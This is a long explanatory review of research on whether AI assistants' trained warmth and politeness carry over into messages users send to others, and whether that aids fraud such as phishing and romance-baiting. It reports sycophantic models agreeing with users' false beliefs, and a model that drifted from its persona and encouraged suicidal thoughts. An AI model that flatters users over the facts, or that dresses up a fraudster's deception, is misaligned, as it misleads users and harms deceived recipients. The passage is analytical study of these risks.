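# How an AI model's trained warmth and courtesy can help its users deceive other people

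## What does it mean for a model's manners to be used on someone else?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. The companies that build these models train them further to be helpful in conversation, and part of that training concerns manners. The assistant learns to greet people, soften bad news and offer more help. People also use assistants to write to each other, and that text has two readers, the user who asked for it and the person who receives it.

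Suppose a landlord whose tenant has missed the rent drafts the message, "Rent's late again. Pay by Friday or I'm starting the paperwork." Asked to tidy this up, an assistant might return, "I hope you're keeping well. I noticed this month's rent hasn't come through yet and wanted to check that everything is all right. Could you send it by Friday? If there's a problem, let me know and we can talk it over." Most people would call that an improvement, and nobody has lied, but the rewrite changes more than the tone. It drops the threat and adds a question about the tenant's welfare and an offer to talk, neither of which came from the landlord.

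Now suppose the sender has no flat to let, but has copied photographs from a real listing and wants a deposit from someone who will never receive the keys. The draft is just as curt, the request is the same, and the assistant writes an equally considerate letter.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) offers a close parallel to the harmless case. People played a human-resources officer at a fictional company and wrote difficult emails, including one refusing a new employee a private office without spoiling his enthusiasm for the job. Some players wrote curt or dismissive messages, and some let their annoyance show after failing a task several times. The researchers then had language models improve the players' emails. The players were only trying to win a game, but the same editing would work on a dishonest email, provided that nothing in the draft revealed the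 lie.

### Developer, user and recipient

Three parties have a stake in the landlord's letter. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how it should talk. The user gives the model a task and reads its answer. The recipient reads what the user sends and did not choose to deal with the model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds software on those models. Anthropic calls such a customer an operator. Operators can give the model a different character, so a letting agency's chatbot may sound chattier or stiffer than the underlying model, but the company that trained the model sets its default manner.

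Anthropic also distinguishes between principals and third parties, and this distinction applies directly to the tenant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses "principals" to mean Anthropic, operators and users. The model should give weight to the instructions of principals, on whose behalf it acts, and to the interests of third parties. If Claude translates for someone, the person who wanted the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing them.

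The tenant is in a worse position than either of those outsiders. Someone talking through a translator is present and can object or ask to hear a sentence again, while the tenant gets a finished letter with the landlord's name at the bottom.

The landlord, as the user, chose the assistant, can compare the draft with the rewrite, and can ask for a less warm version. The landlord also knows that any friendliness on the screen comes from software and can discount it, though many users don't bother. The tenant can do none of this and will naturally assume any kindness in the letter is the landlord's own.

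Communication researchers call this AI-mediated communication. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) follows Hancock, Naaman and Levy in defining it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on one person's behalf. The paper sorts most of the experimental work into studies of how recipients judge a sender once they know that AI helped and studies of how AI assistance changes what senders write. Neither group fully covers a tenant who reads an AI-assisted letter without knowing that AI helped.

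Senders have reasons to hide AI help. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which disclosing AI involvement lowered trust in the sender, because recipients took it as a sign of low effort and insincerity. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, people who sent invitations or condolences came across as less warm when the message appeared to be AI-assisted. An honest landlord might hide the help out of mild embarrassment, but someone trying to steal a deposit has a much stronger motive.

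In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. By default, OpenAI wants the assistant not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties", which covers the person hunting for a flat. But the assistant can apply this rule only if something in the conversation points to the lie, and a sender who has invented a flat will presumably describe it to the assistant as real.

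### Some terms

Everyday speech runs several kinds of good manners together, and the research mostly doesn't.

Warm language signals friendliness, care and closeness to the reader through expressions of empathy, words like "we", an informal register and phrases that validate the reader's feelings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. The idea comes from social psychology, where judging someone's warmth means judging whether they intend to help or harm. The definition concerns users, but a fraudster also needs the recipient of a message to believe that the sender means well.

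*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, measures warmth in this sense using GPT-2, a small and old language model. GPT-2 estimates how probable a passage is after a phrase such as "The friend said" and after a phrase such as "The stranger said". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so a passage scores high if it reads more like something a friend would say.

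Politeness is language that softens demands on the reader and shows regard for their standing and freedom. "Could you send it by Friday?" is polite, and "I've been worried about you" is warm. Either quality can appear without the other, as in a bank's polite but cold letter refusing a loan, or the warm but rude way old friends often talk. Formality is distinct from both, and Nguyen and colleagues scored it separately from empathy, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

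Reassurance means telling the reader not to worry. Unlike a greeting such as "Dear Sam", it often includes a claim about the world, which can be false.

Deference means giving way to another person's wishes, opinions or status. In a chat, an assistant defers to the user, and researchers call it sycophancy when the assistant endorses a user's mistaken belief. In a letter it writes for the user, the deference goes to the recipient ("of course, whatever time suits you").

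A persona is the stable character and manner that a model shows, whether it comes from the developer's training or from written instructions.

The two most relevant kinds of fraud are phishing and romance-baiting. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people click a link, log in, pay or reveal information. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Romance-baiting means building a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", but INTERPOL, the international police organisation, rejects that name in *Words matter* because criminals coined it and it may deter victims from seeking help. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, the scammer usually builds trust through a slowly growing friendship, mentions the money to be made on an investment platform, and then invites the victim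 to try it.

INTERPOL lists phishing, romance-baiting and frauds that use generative AI as separate rising threats, though a single scheme could involve all of them. Tone matters differently in phishing and romance-baiting. A phishing email has to seem plausible for perhaps half a minute, while a romance-baiter has to sound warm over months of conversation, so a finding about tone in one is weak evidence about the other.

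### Trained default, requested tone and ability

A courteous letter can come out of a model for several reasons, and the developer's choice of persona governs only some of them.

One possibility is a trained default. Askell and colleagues describe default behaviour as how the model acts "absent other instructions", and OpenAI calls its defaults the assistant's "best guess" at what people want when they have not specified it. Two defaults in the October 2025 *Model Spec* concern manner. Under "Be warm", OpenAI asks for kindness and a frank friendliness that stops short of the saccharine. Under "Be suitably professional", it asks for courtesy, in the tone of a colleague and not of a close personal friend. Both sit at the lowest level of authority in the document, so a user can displace them without giving an order: someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual reply. (OpenAI revised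 the document in August 2026. The changes it announced in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as false premises and how models should relate to teenagers.)

OpenAI's examples under these headings show an assistant talking to its own user. They don't show how it should sound when it writes as somebody else. A separate guideline is closer to this case. In it, OpenAI prefers the assistant to produce something immediately usable, such as a complete email, over a partial version that needs more work. A complete email has a greeting, a sign-off and a tone, and if the user hasn't chosen the tone, the model will supply one.

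A requested tone is one the user asks for, as in "make this sound friendlier", so the friendliness is the user's decision, whatever the model's usual manner. Ibrahim and colleagues produced warmth both by training and by instruction. They trained five models on warmer versions of existing replies. They also took the original versions of two of those models and, without retraining them, added an instruction to be warm to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation.

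Ability is wider than either, because it covers every tone that a model can produce given a suitable prompt, including tones far from its default. A model that is brisk with its own user may still write a tender love letter on request. A plain request does not always show what a model can do, so when Nguyen and colleagues wanted cold and casual emails from a model, they first tried an instruction alone and then added human emails for it to imitate.

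Suppose a fraudster asks a model to make a letter "sound caring". Making the model's default tone plainer would not change that letter, because the caring tone comes from the request and any capable model could meet it. Now suppose another fraudster writes badly in the victim's language, doesn't know how a decent landlord sounds, and asks only for corrected spelling. If the model also makes the letter more considerate, this fraudster gets help they would not have thought to request. A trait's marginal effect is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For a warm default, that effect depends heavily on how many deceivers never ask for warmth.

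### Four claims

The concern that a developer's choice of manners helps users deceive people combines four claims:

1. Training produces the manner.
2. The manner carries over into text that the model writes in a user's name.
3. The manner makes recipients more compliant, meaning more likely to do what the message asks.
4. The developer could change the manner at acceptable cost.

Any of these can be true while the others are false.

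Before a model is trained as an assistant, it is trained on human writing, including business letters, which are mostly polite. The letters it writes may be courteous because of this earlier training rather than the assistant training. The recipient would read the same text either way, but if the earlier training is the cause, making the assistant's persona more brusque would hardly change the letters.

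Even if training has made an assistant thoroughly warm, its manners may not carry over into what it writes for a user. A model might chat kindly with the landlord and still return a curt letter, reasonably matching the tone of the landlord's draft. It might also carry over only some of its manners. Courtesy fits almost any letter, but the encouragement an assistant gives a nervous student would look odd in a demand for rent.

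People may not do what a pleasant letter asks. They may enjoy the tone and ignore the request, or find so much consideration suspicious in a message about money. Compliance is an action, such as clicking a link, installing an app or sending a deposit. A study in which people rate messages for friendliness or trustworthiness measures something related, but a high rating is weak evidence that someone would send money.

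Even if the other claims were true, people would still disagree about how much would be lost by changing the assistant's manners. Honest landlords and their tenants both benefit from courteous rewriting. Instead of making the whole assistant colder, a developer could try keeping the chat friendly while making rewrites stay closer to the tone of the draft. Users might lose little, or they might lose what they use the service for. How much they would lose affects whether a persona should be treated as dual-use, the usual term for something made for good purposes that can also do serious harm.

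The strength of the evidence varies across the four questions. Whether training produces a manner is the easiest to test, because researchers can train a model in two directions and compare the results. Carry-over is also fairly easy to study, since researchers can compare a draft with its rewrite. Compliance is much harder to test. A clean test needs real recipients, deceptive messages, and two versions that differ only in tone, and most studies of deception have addressed other questions. The trade-off offers the least to measure so far, and part of it is not empirical, because somebody has to decide how to weigh convenience for honest users against losses to the people who receive dishonest letters.

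## Where do a model's warmth and courtesy come from?

Developers build an assistant in two stages. The first, pre-training on a huge body of human writing, leaves the model able to write in almost any manner but without a settled one of its own. The second trains it to respond as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the second stage, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then went on to unrelated text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been trained as an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped.

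Assistant training usually begins with example conversations. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies word by word, the same way it learned to predict other text. The model picks up both the question-and-answer form and the manner of whoever wrote the examples. If the example replies tend to close with an offer of more help, the model's replies will too.

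Imitation is limited because an example shows that a reply is acceptable, but not that it is better than another. Lambert imagines someone panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and "stop overthinking it", while a warmer one opens with "That sounds really stressful" and then gives similar advice. Neither reply is wrong, so choosing between them takes a preference, which developers get by asking for it.

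### From a slight preference to a habit

Raters, who may be people or other AI models, compare replies to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

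Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the probability. For each pair, training the reward model minimises −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the raters' actual choice. This raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose raters choose the warmer of two replies 55% of the time, a preference so slight that they might not notice it. To reproduce this preference, the two replies' scores must differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

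The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for what this training produces when carried out exactly. The new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes. If the warm and blunt replies start out equally likely, a gap of 0.2 gives these results:

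| Strength of training (β) | Warm replies, starting from 50% | Warm replies, starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 98% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% |

With gentle training, the model gives the warm reply about as often as the raters prefer it, but harder training makes it give that reply nearly every time, even though the raters would have chosen the blunt one in 45 of 100 cases.

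The right-hand column matters for letters because pre-training may already have made them courteous. If a model writes courteous letters 95% of the time before preference training, that training can raise the rate very little, however much it changes the way the assistant chats.

The formula applies to any trait of a reply, but Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy. Using prompts in which the user stated a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. Warmth should behave the same way,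 so if raters found it cloying, training would reduce it.

Raters do seem to lean a little towards friendliness. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found slightly more joy and love in the replies that raters chose and slightly more anger in those they rejected, though the two groups overlapped a great deal. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a reply that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief.

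Raters can also reward style even when nobody asked them to judge it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as factuality and helpfulness, mattered to them. Friendliness was not among the seven. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Their ratings were associated with length, formatting and the language of refusals at least as strongly as with text measures of the seven qualities. A developer who wants only accurate answers may therefore still collect ratings that favour style.

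A reward model can exaggerate a stylistic preference in its training data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding a small amount of data that favoured lists (0.7%) raised the rate at which a reward model preferred a list from 51% to 77.5%. Reward models seem to exaggerate the preference for agreeable replies less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured such replies about as much as people did, though they overvalued jargon and vague statements.

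### Writing the character down

Developers can make a model warm without relying on human raters to prefer warm answers. With Claude 3, Anthropic added what it calls character training, aimed at traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, described the method in an interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write down a trait. The model then invents user messages relevant to that trait, writes several answers, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. These rankings replace human ratings, though Anthropic still relies on researchers to check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

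OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Claude's constitution are longer documents that serve a similar purpose. Lambert points out that outsiders can't see how hard a company works to make its model follow such a document, so the text is better evidence of what the company intends than of how its model behaves. Lambert describes character training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026, and the companies have published little about how they set a model's level of warmth.

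OpenAI reversed an update to the personality of GPT-4o, then one of its main models, over concerns about sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this as a real case of the problem they study. Shapira and colleagues mention that OpenAI attributed such failures to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. In terms of the formula, the training had strongly optimised for a score that favoured pleasing people in the moment.

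OpenAI also lets people customise ChatGPT's personality, which makes it harder to distinguish a trained default from a requested tone. Someone who picks a friendly personality for everyday chats has asked for friendliness, but perhaps not in a letter drafted months later.

Research that Lambert reviews found that a personality holds up better when a model is trained on examples of it than when it is requested in a prompt. In that research, versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic were all asked where to buy steroids. All of them declined, each in its own style. The caring version offered to "gently suggest" healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

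### Does a warmer model change only its tone?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested that question on a much larger scale. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to be warmer, while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. Warmth rose steeply over two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its two-pass version. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models came across as warmer.

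Both versions answered questions on general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on all four, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. The larger rise of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract presumably describes particular models and conditions.

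In some of those conditions, the researchers added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the model, or said how much was at stake. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user showed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

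The warm models were also more sycophantic. When users suggested a wrong answer to their own question ("I think the answer is London", about the capital of France), the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

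Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers checked for this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but when the researchers controlled for length, errors were still 6.99 points higher.

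In the most informative check, the researchers rewrote the same replies to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested.

The cold models show that a developer can make a model's tone much plainer without making it less accurate. But the same procedure made the warm models less accurate. The comparison is also imperfect, since the cold replies were more concise and direct as well as less warm, and the researchers had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate because its training was unstable.

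Telling Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be warm reduced their accuracy less, and less consistently, than training them to be warm. But when the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They argue that the study also needed to test a model retrained on the same kind of conversations with the tone left unchanged. They ran this comparison with 15,870 conversations and three models of roughly 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tone-neutral training did about as much damage as the warm training, or more. It cut Llama's score by 14 points on school mathematics and 9 on common misconceptions. In their view, scores fell because long, casual conversations prepare models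 poorly for short factual questions.

Both results could be right. Shi and colleagues retrained only small models and used nearly ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, whose cold models were larger. The one small Llama in the earlier study was also the model that lost general knowledge. The tone-neutral replies were ChatGPT's originals, while GPT-4o had rewritten the warm and cold ones, and that difference might matter as much as the tone.

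Better-matched training data removed most of the damage, but uniform warmth still seems worse for honesty than warmth used only where it fits. Shi and colleagues built a second set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, in two versions. One was warm throughout. The other varied the tone by subject: direct for mathematics, firm where users held mistaken beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The warm version now lowered Llama's mathematics score by only one point. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it lowered the scores of all three models by between 9 and 23 points, and the varied version did better each time.

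The varied version's result is encouraging for developers because it suggests that a model can learn different manners for different jobs. The jobs Shi and colleagues chose did not include writing a letter for someone else.

Like the other team, Ibrahim and colleagues measured what models told their own users, not text that a user would send to someone else. A loss of accuracy is also a different harm from helping a fraudster, who supplies the false claim and needs only a pleasant way to put it. In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues warned that bad actors could use empathetic systems to exploit vulnerable people, but they did not test this. The study does show that training on a few thousand rewritten replies is enough to make a model noticeably warmer, though not how much of ChatGPT's or Claude's manner came about this way.

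### Finding warmth inside the model

Researchers can also adjust a trait without retraining, by intervening in the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, known as its activations. Lambert describes a method called persona vectors. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and record the average activations in each case. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with the trait:

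v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also predict how strongly a reply will show the trait by measuring how far the activations lie along v at the end of the prompt.

A model's default assistant persona corresponds to a direction in its activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares vectors for more than 275 characters, including teachers, engineers, bards and tricksters, and finds that they differ most in how closely they resemble the default assistant. Analysts and researchers are among the most similar to it, and romantics and prophets among the least. The paper describes a model's position along this direction as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can shift it. In one conversation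 with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant persona and encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations above a threshold along the direction prevented this.

With these methods, developers can't easily adjust a model's warmth alone, because warmth and agreement tend to move together. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked mostly with Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. When they steered it away from sycophancy, its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised warmth only to 30. They then transformed the activations so that the directions for warmth and sycophancy no longer overlapped, which raised warmth to 42 or 43 with sycophancy at 51.5. This was an improvement, but warmth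 was still well below its original level.

The link was weaker in the opposite direction. Adding warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5, perhaps because it had little room to rise.

Work on a much more capable model points to a similar link. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong summarising the research, the representations of "loving", "happy" and "calm" were linked to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

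Steering a model along a direction for warmth or empathy may not do much, even where the direction is easy to find. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that steering along empathy directions shifted automated empathy scores only partly. The size of the effect can also depend on what the model is doing. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), adjusting a single internal number in Qwen3.5-4B changed how warm and how distant its replies were, and the change was larger when the model was playing a character than when it was doing ordinary assistant tasks. Writing a letter as somebody's landlord is partly playing a character and partly an ordinary assistant task.

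## Do these manners carry over into text written in someone else's name?

A letter that an assistant writes for a landlord might sound like the assistant, the landlord or neither. Researchers study how far a model's manner carries over by comparing what people write with what models write for the same purpose.

Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison with their human-resources game. Models rewrote the players' emails and also wrote their own for the same five awkward situations. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph of more than 600 emails for empathy and formality, and the researchers averaged the scores for each email.

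The models' own emails clustered at the high end of the empathy and formality scales, while the human emails varied much more. When a model rewrote a human email, it moved the email towards that same range, and the emails that started furthest away changed most. One player told a new father that the company was very rigid and would make no allowance for his childcare. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating him on the birth of his son, and the empathy score rose by 5 points on the seven-point scale. The player's draft had mentioned childcare but not a baby. The model presumably took that detail from the scenario description, so it used a true fact about the recipient to express concern that the sender hadn't shown.

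The game's instructions called for some of this warmth. Those for refusing the private office specify a "warm, professional email", and all five situations reward tact, so models writing from scratch may just have been following instructions. The human players had the same instructions, but some were clearly not trying to be good HR officers. One answered the request for an office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from differences in effort and in how closely they followed the instructions.

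People have checked little of the scoring. Two people and Gemini rated the same four emails, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha is 0.62 for empathy and 0.43 for formality in the paper's text, but 0.60 and 0.58 in its table. Whichever figures are right, four emails are too few to establish much. Accommodating the recipient also raises an email's empathy score, so an email that offered flexible hours in flat prose could score well. These problems matter more for small differences than for a change as obvious as the one in the new father's email.

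GPT-4o played the recipient and judged whether each email worked. It passed 23.5% of the human attempts, 48% of Qwen 3's and 54% of Kimi K2's. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote human drafts for the private-office scenario, their pass rates rose from 40% to nearly 100%. These figures reflect GPT-4o's judgments, which may differ from what would persuade a human employee.

### Asking for a cold email

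Nguyen and colleagues tried to get cold, casual emails from Qwen 3 30B, a fairly small model. The instruction alone failed, even though it asked for the lowest score on both scales. When they added players' emails as examples, more of the rewrites moved in the intended direction.

They then measured how surprising the players' cold emails were to the model, using a quantity called perplexity. As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

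perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is higher when the model gave the actual tokens lower probabilities. If it gave each one a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

| Emails | Perplexity without cold examples | Perplexity with cold examples |
|---|---|---|
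| Cold, casual emails by people | 38.96 | 10.80 |
| Other emails by people | 16.18 | 14.63 |
| Cold, casual emails by the model | 2.45 | 2.38 |

A perplexity of 38.96 means that the model typically gave the players' actual words a probability of about 2.6%. The other human emails are a better baseline than the model's own emails, because a model's output is usually predictable to that model. Those human emails had a perplexity of 16.18, so human emails in general were hard for the model to predict, and the cold, casual ones were harder.

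With examples, the cold emails became less surprising than the other human emails. The model seems to have picked up the manner itself. If the examples had helped by supplying names and situations from the same game, the other human emails should also have become much more predictable, and they barely did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this style is still difficult for models to mimic, since 10.80 is well above 2.38. But the results also fit a model that can follow the style when shown examples and rarely adopts it otherwise.

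The test was extreme. Some of the players' cold emails contain insults, and one contains a death threat, which a model has other reasons to avoid. A landlord who wants a brisk rent reminder is asking for something much milder.

### What editing adds

An email has a recipient, so a model has some reason to make it kind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied text with no recipient. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

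They counted emotional words using the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list that links words to positive or negative sentiment and to eight emotions, including trust. The models' edits increased positive words by 37–54% and trust-related words by 17–53%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. But the models also increased negative words by 24–38%, so their edits made the essays more emotional overall, not just more cheerful.

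The models also made the essays less personal. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Even when asked for only the necessary corrections, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. Warm writing relies heavily on "I", "you" and "we", so an essay that loses pronouns and gains positive adjectives may sound more promotional than friendly. In emails, by contrast, the models added explicit concern for the reader, so which manners carry over seems to depend on what the model is writing.

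Word counts also don't account for context. "Safe" would count the same in "these cars are safe" and "nobody could call these cars safe". A sentence can also reassure readers without using any word on the list.

The proportion of emotional words can also rise because other words disappear. Besides pronouns, the models cut determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25–50%. If pronouns and determiners together fell from a fifth of an essay to a tenth, the remaining words, including the emotional ones, would take up an eighth more of the text. This could explain part of the rise in positive words, but probably not most of it.

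Abdulhai and colleagues found a related pattern in peer reviews that people had submitted under their own names to a 2026 machine-learning conference, which prohibited AI-generated reviews. A detection tool classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received one fully human review and one fully AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) The models may have given higher scores, but reviewers who break the rules to save time may also be more lenient than their colleagues.

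### How much examples and human editing remove

A user who dislikes the model's usual style can show it some of their own writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers, along with a summary of what to write next. They used classifiers trained on the writers' real texts to guess who had written the result.

Examples helped most with emails. When GPT-4o saw only the summary, the correct author was among the classifiers' top five candidates for 29% of emails. With five examples, this rose to 60%, compared with 80% for real emails. For blogs, examples raised the figure from 17% to 39%, compared with 96% for real posts. Using ten examples instead of two made little difference. Subject matter accounts for some of these matches, since the classifiers could also identify authors by their usual topics.

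Newer models still have this problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. To judge the imitations, they used a model that represents texts as points, usually placing texts by the same author close together. They counted an imitation as successful if it was close enough to the person's real reviews.

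Five of the models succeeded between 0% and 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but it copied heavily. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the examples, compared with 58 among the reviewers' own texts. A longer prompt with detailed style guidance made little difference to most of the models.

Impersonating a particular reviewer is much harder than writing a less warm letter. The model has to reproduce the reviewer's punctuation, mistakes and favourite phrases, and it could get all of these wrong while being as blunt as the user wanted. These failures are therefore weak evidence that models can't change their tone.

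Two other studies looked more directly at emotion. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, used one-sentence prompts without examples to have GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write poems in the style of Walt Whitman or William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump or Barack Obama. The models came close to the originals in readability and sentence complexity but did not fully match their emotional content, and perplexity was the best single clue that a model had written the text. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reports a similar result for social media posts. After researchers adjusted the models' output to reduce differences in features such as sentence length, its emotional tone still distinguished it from human writing.

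Users can also edit the text themselves. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to do this for kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. The participants gave OpenAI's o4-mini details to draft from, then edited the drafts to sound like themselves. They also wrote other pieces without help.

Editing made the drafts more like each participant's own writing, but they remained closer to the model's style. The participants apparently didn't notice, since they judged the edited pieces just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Some edits removed the model's effusiveness. One person changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added clichés of their own.

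The comparison may understate how well editing worked. Participants did different tasks with and without the model, so the researchers might have compared someone's edited apology with their unaided wedding vows. The style measure also covers far more than warmth. Even so, these people were trying to sound like themselves and had to spend at least two minutes on each draft. Someone sending a rent reminder may not take that long.

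People do notice when a model has written most of their text. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Compared with people who had no access, those who used it heavily said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. Those who used it only lightly, for instance to find information or get advice, wrote essays much like those of people without access.

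### Is assistant training the cause?

Models tended to write positively well before the current generation. According to *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024), GPT-3.5's short stories were more positive and varied less than those people wrote from the same prompts. Researchers often suspect that assistant training is the cause. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training models on human ratings may reward text that most people find convincing, which could make it both more emotional and more analytical.

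One way to test this is to compare a base model, which has only been pre-trained, with its assistant-trained version. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of several models the same openings from human-written news articles, stories, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations about as long as the human originals. Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-generated text, flagged 98.5% of the assistant-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

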